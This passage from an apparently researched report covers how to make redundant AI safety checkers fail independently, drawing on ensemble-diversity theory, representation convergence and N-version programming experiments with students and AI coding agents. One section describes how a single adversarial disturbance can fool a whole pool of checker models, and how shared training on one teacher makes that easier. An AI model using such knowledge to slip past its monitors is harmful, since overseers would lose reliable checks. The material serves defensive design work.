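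Those numbers show that the groups complement each other, but not that diffusion is the reason. The models differed in accuracy and training data, and two groups of three ordinary models would also have solved somewhat different problems. One of the diffusion families, Dream, was converted from an ordinary language model, so it may have kept that model's blind spots.

*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It compares two versions of one diffusion model that had different post-training, in one case transferred from an ordinary autoregressive model. The two versions solved overlapping but different sets of the mathematics problems that the original model had failed.

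### Whether capable models converge anyway

One influential hypothesis implies that such differences will fade. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The claim concerns representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. Photographs and sentences record the same world, so as networks model that world better, their representations should become more alike.

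To test the hypothesis, researchers often give two networks the same items, find the k items that each network places closest to a given item, and calculate the share that appears on both lists. With n items in total, the lists from two unrelated networks would share k/(n − 1) of their entries on average, or 1% when k is 10 and n is 1,001.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) applied this test to four transformers and a Mamba model. In the final layer, pairs of transformers shared 39% of neighbours on one set of items and 47% on another, while pairs that included Mamba shared 23% and 31%. Chance would give 0.6%. The gap between the two kinds of pair was smallest in the middle layers and largest at the end, where the model predicts the next word.

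Other measures compare the overall layout of the items, and the evidence for convergence on these measures has weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look alike by accident. Longer lists of numbers produce higher scores even for unrelated networks. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items of one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them were not similar.

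Philosophers have also objected to the stronger claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are converging to, since a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation.

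Even if the hypothesis were confirmed, it would not settle whether one system can catch another's mistakes. Two checkers can agree on which plans are similar but disagree on which are safe, and checkers with very different representations can still learn the same false rule from an outdated manual. Goel and colleagues' finding that errors grow more alike as models improve is more worrying, because it concerns the mistakes themselves.

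### How many disturbances fool a whole pool

A small change to an input can make a model answer wrongly, and an attacker facing several checkers would like one change that fools them all. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a pool of models withstands such attacks. It estimates the smallest number of distinct changes that together fool a chosen share of the pool, and divides it by the number of models. In a pool of 20, the score for fooling every model is 1/20 = 0.05 if one change fools them all, and 1 if each model needs its own.

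The team built three pools of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits. In the first, the networks differed only in their random initialization. The second added differences in training data and settings, and the third added different architectures. The third pool was substantially harder to fool than the other two with small disturbances, and it remained harder to fool as the disturbances grew. Its classifiers were also slightly more accurate, averaging 99.2% against 98.0% and 98.3% for the other two, so the different architectures may not fully explain the result.

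Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained the networks in the most varied pool on labels from a single teacher network. It now took far fewer disturbances to fool 85% of the pool, although each network on its own was about as hard to fool as before.

The effect also appeared in language models. In a pool of eight from five developers, it took an average of 5.4 distinct disturbances to defeat every model. After all eight had trained on the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-R1, it took 4.1. In a pool of six, five of them from one family, the number fell only from 3.3 to 3.1, but it dropped to 1.7 after further training on the output of a Claude model. These counts depend on how well the researchers searched, and resisting deliberate disturbances isn't the same as making different mistakes in ordinary use. But training models on the output of the same model can evidently undo some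 of the protection that different designs provide.

### What to vary first on a limited budget

A utility that trains its own small models should begin by training the same network from different random initializations, which requires no new data or design work. After three to five networks, the money is better spent on a model that uses a different learning method and different data. Changing only the hyperparameters is cheap but adds little diversity. The utility can also use training objectives that reward models for differing from one another.

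Few buyers can have a large language model trained from scratch, so they have to choose among existing ones:

1. Rule out candidates that share a base model or learned from the same teacher. This costs little more than a question to each supplier.
2. Among the rest, look for different data and different later training before a different architecture. If two candidates are otherwise equal, prefer the hybrid or state-space model as a partner for a transformer.
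3. Include an older or weaker model in the trial. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on 193 puzzles. GPT-6.1 failed about 45 of them. The current Claude Opus 5.5 solved 12 of those, but its predecessor, Opus 4.8, solved 18, although it solved fewer puzzles overall.
4. If there are too many candidates to test, compare how they write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how much better two models' answers to everyday prompts compress together than apart, which needs no answer key. Sets of five models that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable sets.
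5. Spend what remains on test plans from the control room, and choose the pair with the fewest joint failures, whatever their designs.

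## Training models to disagree

Changing the data or the architecture leaves the differences between models to chance. A developer can instead set the training objective so that a model scores better when its answers differ from those of the other models. This might appeal to a utility with only one dataset and one network design. But each model also has to be right, and when a case has only one right answer, rewarding different answers conflicts with rewarding correct ones.

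### Why an average gains from spread

Suppose a utility uses two systems to forecast the load on a line and acts on the average of their forecasts. The systems forecast 8 and 13 megawatts, and the true load turns out to be 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average forecast is 10.5, and its squared error is only 0.25.

The missing 6.25 is the spread of the forecasts, each of which lies 2.5 from their average (2.5² = 6.25). *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) showed that this relation, now called the ambiguity decomposition, always holds. Let fᵢ be the prediction of model i, f̄ the average prediction and y the true value.

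1. Split each model's error into its distance from the average and the error of the average: fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).
2. Square both sides: (fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².
3. Average over the models. The middle term vanishes, because distances above and below an average cancel.

Rearranging gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. How much averaging helps depends on which side of the truth each forecast falls. Forecasts of 12 and 13 also have squared errors of 4 and 9, but their spread is only 0.25, and the squared error of their average is 6.25, 25 times as large as before.

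The operator can calculate the spread before anyone measures the load. If the forecasts are 8 and 13, their squared errors must average at least 6.25. Close agreement is much less informative, since the forecasters may share a mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby also used the spread to choose training examples. They repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and added the one on which five small networks disagreed most to the training set. These networks learned the test function with clearly lower error than networks trained on random examples.

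### Why votes behave differently

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the result to many other ways of scoring predictions:

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is error that no model could avoid. Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction across all the training sets it might have had, and variance is how much its predictions vary around that typical one. Diversity is the expected spread of the models' predictions, and its formula depends on the score. The method of combining the models must also suit the score. It is the ordinary average for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy, the usual score for classifiers that output probabilities.

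Diversity lowers the error only if bias and variance stay the same, and they usually don't. When Wood and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, ensembles of very small networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones. The larger networks still made better ensembles because their bias and variance were much lower.

The equation doesn't apply to "safe" or "unsafe" votes. If three checkers split two to one, the disagreement does no harm when the majority is right, but the same split makes the group do worse than its average member when the majority is wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers count only as right or wrong, the effect of disagreement always depends on the right answer, whatever rule combines the votes.

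Take three checkers that judge 1,000 plans and each get 40 wrong. Their 120 wrong verdicts could fall in several ways.

| Wrong verdicts on each affected plan | Plans with a split vote | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 120 | 0% |
| Two | 60 | 6% |
| Three | 0 | 4% |

Checkers that always fail together have no split votes and a 4% error rate. A training method that moved them to the middle row would add disagreement but raise the error rate from 4% to 6%. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared many measures of disagreement between classifiers, and the results led them to doubt that such measures help in building better ensembles.

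### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all the networks of an ensemble at the same time and added a term for difference to each network's loss. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give the loss for network i as

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − y)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄) × (sum of fⱼ − f̄ over the other networks).

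Since all the distances from the average add up to zero, the second term equals −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². A network therefore lowers its loss by moving away from the group, and λ sets how much that counts. At each step, training shifts a prediction by an amount proportional to

−[(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)].

For the forecasts of 8 and 13, with a true value of 10, the shifts are as follows, before scaling by the step size.

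| Weight λ | Shift of the forecast of 8 | Shift of the forecast of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up 2 | Down 3 |
| 0.5 | Up 0.75 | Down 1.75 |
| 1 | Down 0.5 | Down 0.5 |

With λ at 0, each network trains alone and moves towards the truth. With λ at 1, only the average forecast matters. Because that average is 10.5, slightly too high, both forecasts come down, and the one that was already too low gets worse.

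Brown and colleagues show that this method follows from the ambiguity decomposition, and that λ controls how far training shifts from reducing each network's error to reducing the error of their average. In their tests, the method clearly beat simple ensembles on some tasks and was competitive with bagging, boosting and other established methods.

These networks were small, and small networks often need help to fit the data. Large networks more often fit the data too closely and learn its random quirks. To prevent this, developers use regularisation, meaning any constraint that favours simpler rules. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, show that the reward for difference in negative correlation learning has the opposite effect, which is a reason to expect large networks trained this way to fit the data too closely.

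### Disagreement on cases the data don't settle

A reward for difference makes more sense where the training data allow several answers. Lee, Yao and Finn give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds both fit perfectly. An ordinary ensemble is little help here, because all its networks tend to pick up whichever rule is simpler. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose this instead:

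1. Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, that all have to label the training pictures correctly.
2. Show it unlabelled pictures from the place where it will work, which include some cows on sand. Penalise the heads for mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. A reward for opposite answers wouldn't do, because a head that always contradicts another is using the same rule.
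3. Have a person label the few pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

They tested the method on bird photographs, with training pictures that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8% accuracy, and the new method reached 82.4% with 16 labels. Using labels to choose between the ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

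The advantage is smaller, or absent, when the misleading clue does not perfectly predict the correct answer. When developers could use group labels to tune both methods on a standard set of celebrity faces, a rival method reached 81.1% accuracy on the hardest group and Lee and colleagues' method reached 55.0%. Without those labels, the rival fell to 40.6%, while Lee and colleagues' method stayed at 55.0%.

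Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in turn. The first trains normally. The second has to fit the same labelled data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled cases:

penalty = −α log(p₁q₂ + q₁p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for "safe", q₁ and q₂ are their probabilities for "unsafe", and α sets the weight of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its verdict at random according to its probabilities. If both give "safe" 90%, that chance is 18% and the penalty is 1.71α. If the second model switches to 10%, the chance rises to 82% and the penalty drops to 0.20α.

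The table shows the accuracy of the better of two models when the unlabelled pictures came from the same source as the test.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour gave away the answer in training only | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Birds, with a few exceptions to the background rule | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household and office items in a new style of picture | 50.4% | 51.1% |

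Accuracy was 88.8% when the unlabelled tumour images came from a different hospital than the test images. So the method works best when the training data contain a strong false clue that doesn't hold in the unlabelled cases.

Suppose every unsafe plan in a grid operator's archive came from the emergency desk, whose forms carry a special code. A checker trained on the archive might learn to detect the code instead of the danger. Recent unlabelled plans include safe ones from the same desk. Training a second checker to disagree with the first on these recent plans would push it to use something other than the code. An engineer could then inspect a dozen plans on which the two differ.

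The method can't correct an outdated manual if the manual determined the labels, because both checkers have to reproduce those labels. It also doesn't necessarily produce a backup. In the cow example, one head has learned about backgrounds, so it isn't a reliable substitute when the other fails. Disagreement between the two can still serve as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five kinds of object, then showed them pictures of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave some answer a probability above 90%, whereas those trained to disagree mostly stayed below 70%. Training them to disagree lowered accuracy on the familiar objects only slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

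The choice of unlabelled cases also matters. If recent plans use a new form, the second checker can agree with the first on old forms and disagree on new ones without learning anything about danger. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when it is easier to tell labelled and unlabelled cases apart than to find another rule.

### Forced difference in large networks

The largest test of rewarding models for differing on the training data itself produced evidence against the idea. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four networks each. They used four loss terms, each of which could reward or penalise difference.

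| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewarded | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% showed no clear change |
| Difference penalised | 56% of 82 got worse | 74% of 149 did as well or better |

"Large" here includes ResNet-18, which is much smaller than current language models. On ImageNet, three such networks reached 71.49% accuracy without a reward, 71.10% with a reward weight of 0.5 and 70.16% with a weight of 0.9. At a weight of 1, only the error of the average counts.

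Abe and colleagues trace the harm to the reward's effect on answers that are already right. If three networks each give the correct answer a probability of 99%, they can differ more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one drops to 60%, the average falls to 86%. Small networks make more mistakes and uncertain predictions, so disagreement can help them more. A reward that affected only mistakes would have to identify them in advance, and a developer who could do that would simply correct them. The team found that the reward added the most disagreement on test cases that an ordinary ensemble would mostly have got right.

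The explanation implies that forecasts of quantities should avoid the problem, since one can be too high and another too low. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large networks predicting numbers can benefit from the reward. They also found no published case in which such rewards significantly improved large classifiers without additional data. This fits the results with unlabelled pictures, where the models have to differ on cases that the labels don't settle.

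Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks and found that ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of a single design with the same average performance. Choosing stronger networks helped far more, even though strong networks agreed with one another more often. But these results concern the ensemble's averaged answer. An operator who lets any one checker stop a plan cares more about how often all the checkers are wrong at once, which could fall even if the averaged answer gets slightly worse.

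Training models only to reduce the error of their averaged prediction is riskier still. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé et al., 2023) compared this joint training with separate training for eight network designs on ImageNet. Joint training was less accurate for all eight, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly.

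If the true load is 10 and two networks forecast 10 − d and 10 + d, each has a squared error of d², the spread is also d², and their average is exactly right. Joint training therefore gives forecasts of 0 and 20 the same perfect score as two forecasts of 10. With a weight above 1 on the spread, the score keeps improving as d grows, so training can push the forecasts apart indefinitely. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any loss that has no upper limit.

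"Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion" describes how models trained together can learn errors that cancel on the training data but cancel less fully on new cases. The paper calls this learner collusion, although it requires no scheming. In its experiments, the damage typically appeared as the weight on the joint loss approached 1, so a modest weight may be safe. The paper still generally recommends training the models separately.

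### Varied answers and different errors

Developers of language models face a similar choice in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The model can end up giving nearly the same answer every time. A bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the batch can counteract this, but it rewards variety within one model, and models need to make different errors from each other to serve as backups.

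Suppose the operator asks a model to list ways a plan could go wrong, and the model includes a particular hazard in 1% of its lists. The chance that ten lists all omit it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If a bonus for variety raises the 1% to 10%, that chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if the model has never learned about the hazard, the bonus does not supply that knowledge, and even a thousand varied lists will probably omit it. A second model that always gives the same list is then a better backup, provided that list contains the hazard.

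Two models can also each become more varied and still share all their blind spots. Jiang and colleagues found that models repeat both themselves and one another. These are separate problems, and a bonus for variety within one model addresses only the repetition of its own answers. It may not do even that if it compares wording, because a model can then earn it by paraphrasing, much as jointly trained networks can score well with errors that cancel.

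To train two models to make different errors, a developer has to compare them on the same cases and reward the second for being right where the first is wrong. Boosting has long done this for simple models by focusing each new model on the mistakes of earlier ones. Large networks often make almost no mistakes on their training data, so the developer would need new cases that have reliable answers and are not in the final test.

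### Signs that the reward is doing harm

Anyone who uses a diversity term should also train the same number of networks separately, on the same data and with the same computing budget, and compare the two sets on cases that neither has seen. Several results should count against the term:

- **The members get worse and the set doesn't get better.** A higher diversity score can't make up for this.
- **The spread of numerical forecasts far exceeds the squared error of their average.** One case like 8 and 13 proves nothing, but Jeffares and colleagues saw this pattern across whole test sets when the weight approached 1.
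- **Constant offsets explain much of the spread.** If one forecaster is usually 3 megawatts above the group and another 3 below, subtract those offsets and calculate the spread again. In the jointly trained sets, this typically removed about half of it.
- **Results on new cases fall further behind results on the training data** than they do for the separately trained set.
- **The added disagreement falls on cases that the ordinary set gets right.** The operator then has more alarms to investigate and catches no more mistakes.
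- **The all-wrong rate stays the same,** however much the disagreement has grown.
- **Removing one model causes a jump in error.** Jeffares and colleagues dropped members at random, which did little damage to separately trained sets and a great deal to jointly trained ones. An operator should reject a set that fails this test even if its combined accuracy is excellent, because its members can't take over from one another.

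## Having separate teams build the same system

A utility can give several suppliers the same written requirements for its second checker and let them choose the data, architecture and training objective. It forbids the suppliers to confer, hoping that people who work separately will make different choices and therefore different mistakes. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. N teams each write a program from the same specification of what it must do. All N programs then run on every input, and a vote decides which answer to use.

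In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a method that includes rules for isolating the teams and a fixed protocol for any communication. Some supporters expected voting among the versions to make up for much cheaper programming, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depended on the teams' errors being unrelated.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million test cases

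Aircraft and railway engineers were already using separately written programs before anyone rigorously tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities who each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students worked alone but could consult any textbook. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistake from every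 program.

The 27 programs then ran on a million more cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed. Independent errors would have produced about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

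Voting still helped a great deal. The last row of this table follows from the programs' individual failure counts.

| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 700 |
| Majority of three, averaged over the possible trios | 40 |
| Majority of three if errors were independent | About 1 |

An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have been right to use three of them, but would have predicted only about one-fortieth of the failures that occurred.

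About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but several students forgot one of the two possibilities. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first failed too. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both. Experience didn't prevent them either. A participant with more than ten years of professional programming made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.

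Avizienis, who had called the rarity of shared errors the method's "fundamental conjecture", objected that the students had worked too casually on too small a problem. Several of his former students made similar criticisms and pointed to their own experiments, which had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it. The reply also explains that counting identical faults isn't enough, because faults in unrelated parts of the code made some programs fail on the same cases.

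### When one method's hard cases are easy for another

Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains these results by the fact that some input cases are so difficult that many of the programs people would write by a given method would fail on them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the formula to teams that use different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the share of programs built by method A that would fail on case x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B.

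1. Draw one program of each kind at random. On case x, both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x).
2. Averaged over the cases that arise in use, the chance that both fail is the mean of this product.
3. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Therefore

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It can be negative only when the teams use different methods, because with the same method it equals the variance of difficulty, which is never negative. When it is negative, the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

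Suppose two methods each produce the kind of grid checker described earlier, which fails 40% of the time on one tenth of plans and never on the rest, so it is wrong on 4% of plans overall.

| Overlap between the two hard tenths | Covariance, in percentage points | Both checkers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +1.44 | 1.6% |
| One plan in 100, as chance would give | 0 | 0.16% |
| None | −0.16 | 0% |

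If the two methods' hard cases don't overlap, one method might do poorly on plans that involve old switches and the other on plans that involve several repair crews. If two of the operator's three checkers then use method A and one uses B, the majority is wrong only when both A checkers fail, which happens on 1.6% of plans. If all three used A, the majority would be wrong on 3.5%.

Using different methods can also make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose methods A and B always fail on one group of plans, B and C on a second, and A and C on a third, and each group makes up 2% of all plans. Each method fails on 4% of plans, but a majority vote among three checkers, one built by each method, is wrong on 6%. Three checkers all built by method A would be wrong on only 4%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix when two of three must agree.

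If one objection is enough to stop a plan, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, other things being equal, the builder should use every available method and spread the methods as evenly as possible across the checkers. For example, five checkers built by three methods should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

A buyer can't assume that the covariance is negative. It was positive in data from the 1986 experiment and negative in another experiment where researchers had planted the errors, a case Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Measuring the covariance takes many programs from each method, which no ordinary project has. Even if it is positive, using two equally reliable methods can be expected to give fewer joint failures than using one, as long as their hard cases differ somewhat.

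### Two experiments with AI programmers

Few companies could afford to have many versions of a program written. AI has made this cheap, and in 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether AI programmers make mistakes independently of one another.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus reused the 1986 specification. They ran 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 test cases, and they then ran those 48 on a million more. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent.

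One mistake in geometry caused most of the joint failures. For two of the conditions, the program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a much smaller one may contain them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

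Changing the tool or the language gave little protection. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same cases, and 87 of those 121 were pairs of programs from different tools. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, where the wording about angles is ambiguous. But the requirement about the circle seems clear, and Knight and Leveson attributed comparable faults in their experiment to a poor grasp of geometry and numerical analysis.

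The team then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios.

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Median failures per million | 0 | 0 |
| Mean failures per million | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the drop in the mean comes from one very bad program, which accounts for 218 of the 387 and which two sound partners can always outvote. The other 47 programs average 173 failures, and a drop from 173 to 131 is only about a quarter. Voting did little about the circle mistake, because a trio fails on those cases whenever two of its members share the fault.

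In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each prompt was a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they simulated votes among the rest and counted a vote as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. If errors had been independent, votes of five would have reached about 0.95, so they achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have given.

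| Versions in the vote | Share of possible gain, three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mixed models, languages or prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking for unconventional solutions therefore had very little effect, and changing the model had the most. The choice of models also mattered. Votes of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least related, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But the best pair had a reliability of only 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

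Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two checkers that share such a fault might disagree about current plans but later both miss a dangerous one.

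Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with AI a useful engineering strategy, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models lack the independence it requires. Much of the difference comes from their choice of baseline. Ron and colleagues compare a vote with an average program, while Nogueira and colleagues compare it with independent errors and with the best single model. The baseline also matters in the missile experiment, where no trio could beat the 27 perfect programs.

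A buyer who knows which program is best should use that one, but an acceptance test may not reveal which it is. The worst program in the missile experiment passed a test of 200 random cases, although it fails on about one case in 96 and so had only a one-in-eight chance of passing. Voting protects a buyer who has unknowingly chosen such a program. It gives much less protection against the circle mistake, which causes a failure on about one case in 2,400. A program with that fault passes 200 random cases 92% of the time, and a test would need about 7,150 cases to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

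Both experiments used models weaker than today's best, and it's unclear how stronger ones would change the results. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their set shared fewer failures with others, whereas Goel and colleagues found that errors on multiple-choice tests grew more alike as models improved. The different tasks may explain the different findings. In the programming problems, weak models often shared simple faults that the strongest avoided, such as code too slow for large inputs.

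### Aircraft, railways and reactors

Engineers have used separately written programs where lives depend on them, usually alongside other protections. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when the results differed.

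In both systems, a disagreement between the programs led to a safe state, so nobody had to work out immediately which program was right. A grid operator can sometimes do the same by leaving a line as it is. But in fire weather, leaving the power on may be dangerous, so somebody has to decide in advance what should happen after each kind of disagreement.

Requirements for flight controls are much stricter. A catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which engineers usually translate as at most a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately built versions fail independently at this level of reliability.

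Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used different software and different processors in the A320, A330 and A340. Certification didn't rely on the different software, which was only an additional reason for confidence. Boeing used different processors in the 777 but decided against separately written software because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise reach every version. Civil aviation guidelines allowed a manufacturer to offer software diversity as an alternative to some standard checks, but only if it could demonstrate the benefit.

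By 2001, no one had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in systems protected in this way. But Littlewood and colleagues add that too little data had been published to tell how much the diversity had contributed to this record.

Protection systems in nuclear plants often have two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. British nuclear operators commissioned *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000), a guide to making such channels differ. It covers teams, specifications, programming languages, development methods, tests, compilers, operating systems and hardware. The channels can also perform different functions, just as aircraft carry instruments that estimate altitude from different physical principles.

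Littlewood and Strigini found no statistical evidence for ranking these measures, so they base their advice on reasoning about how faults arise. They put separation of the teams first, followed by differences early in development, when people decide what the system should measure and which algorithm it should use. An early difference tends to carry through to later stages, since two algorithms lead to different code, which may also keep one compiler fault from affecting both channels. A later difference, such as translating the algorithm into a second language, doesn't correct a mistake in the algorithm itself, as the circle mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust shows.

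For the grid operator, using different functions would mean having one checker read maintenance records and another read the switches' sensors. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different measurements doesn't guarantee independence, because the programs that process them can contain related design faults.

### What a customer can give every supplier by mistake

IEEE Standard 1012, which covers the independent checking of software, requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Their staff may also have moved between the same few laboratories. Even if the suppliers have nothing in common, the customer can introduce a common cause of failure through the specification, tests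 or graders.

If a specification omits crews on neighbouring lines, every careful supplier will build a checker that ignores them. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which researchers obtained two independent formal specifications and used mathematics to find inconsistencies before programming began. In another experiment, the teams received specifications in three different languages, but one person had written them all, so any misconception that person had could have reached every team.

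Too much detail in a specification causes a different problem, because it can lead the teams to similar designs. One of the critics' experiments used a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, and the programmers generally followed its diagrams from top to bottom. A customer buying AI systems can cause the same problem by giving every supplier the same worked examples, with the reasoning written out. It's better to state which plans are dangerous and let the suppliers decide how to detect them.

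Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Comparing two versions' outputs would also miss the circle mistake if both versions contained it, though some engineers have proposed saving money by treating such agreement as proof of correctness.

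If every supplier uses the same model to rate answers during fine-tuning, each checker can learn that model's mistakes before the customer tests anything. The reference program used in testing can also be wrong. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment would have missed any fault shared by the reference and all 27 student programs.

A grid operator can check for these problems as follows.

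| What to separate | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Have two groups draft them without seeing each other's work. Apply both drafts to the same sample plans and settle every difference before ordering. |
| Models and training | Compare the suppliers' training records for shared base models, data and grading models. |
| People | Ask which subcontractors and data-labelling firms each supplier uses, and look for names that appear twice. |
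| Questions during development | Keep a log. Send corrections of fact to everyone, but don't pass one supplier's design ideas to another. |
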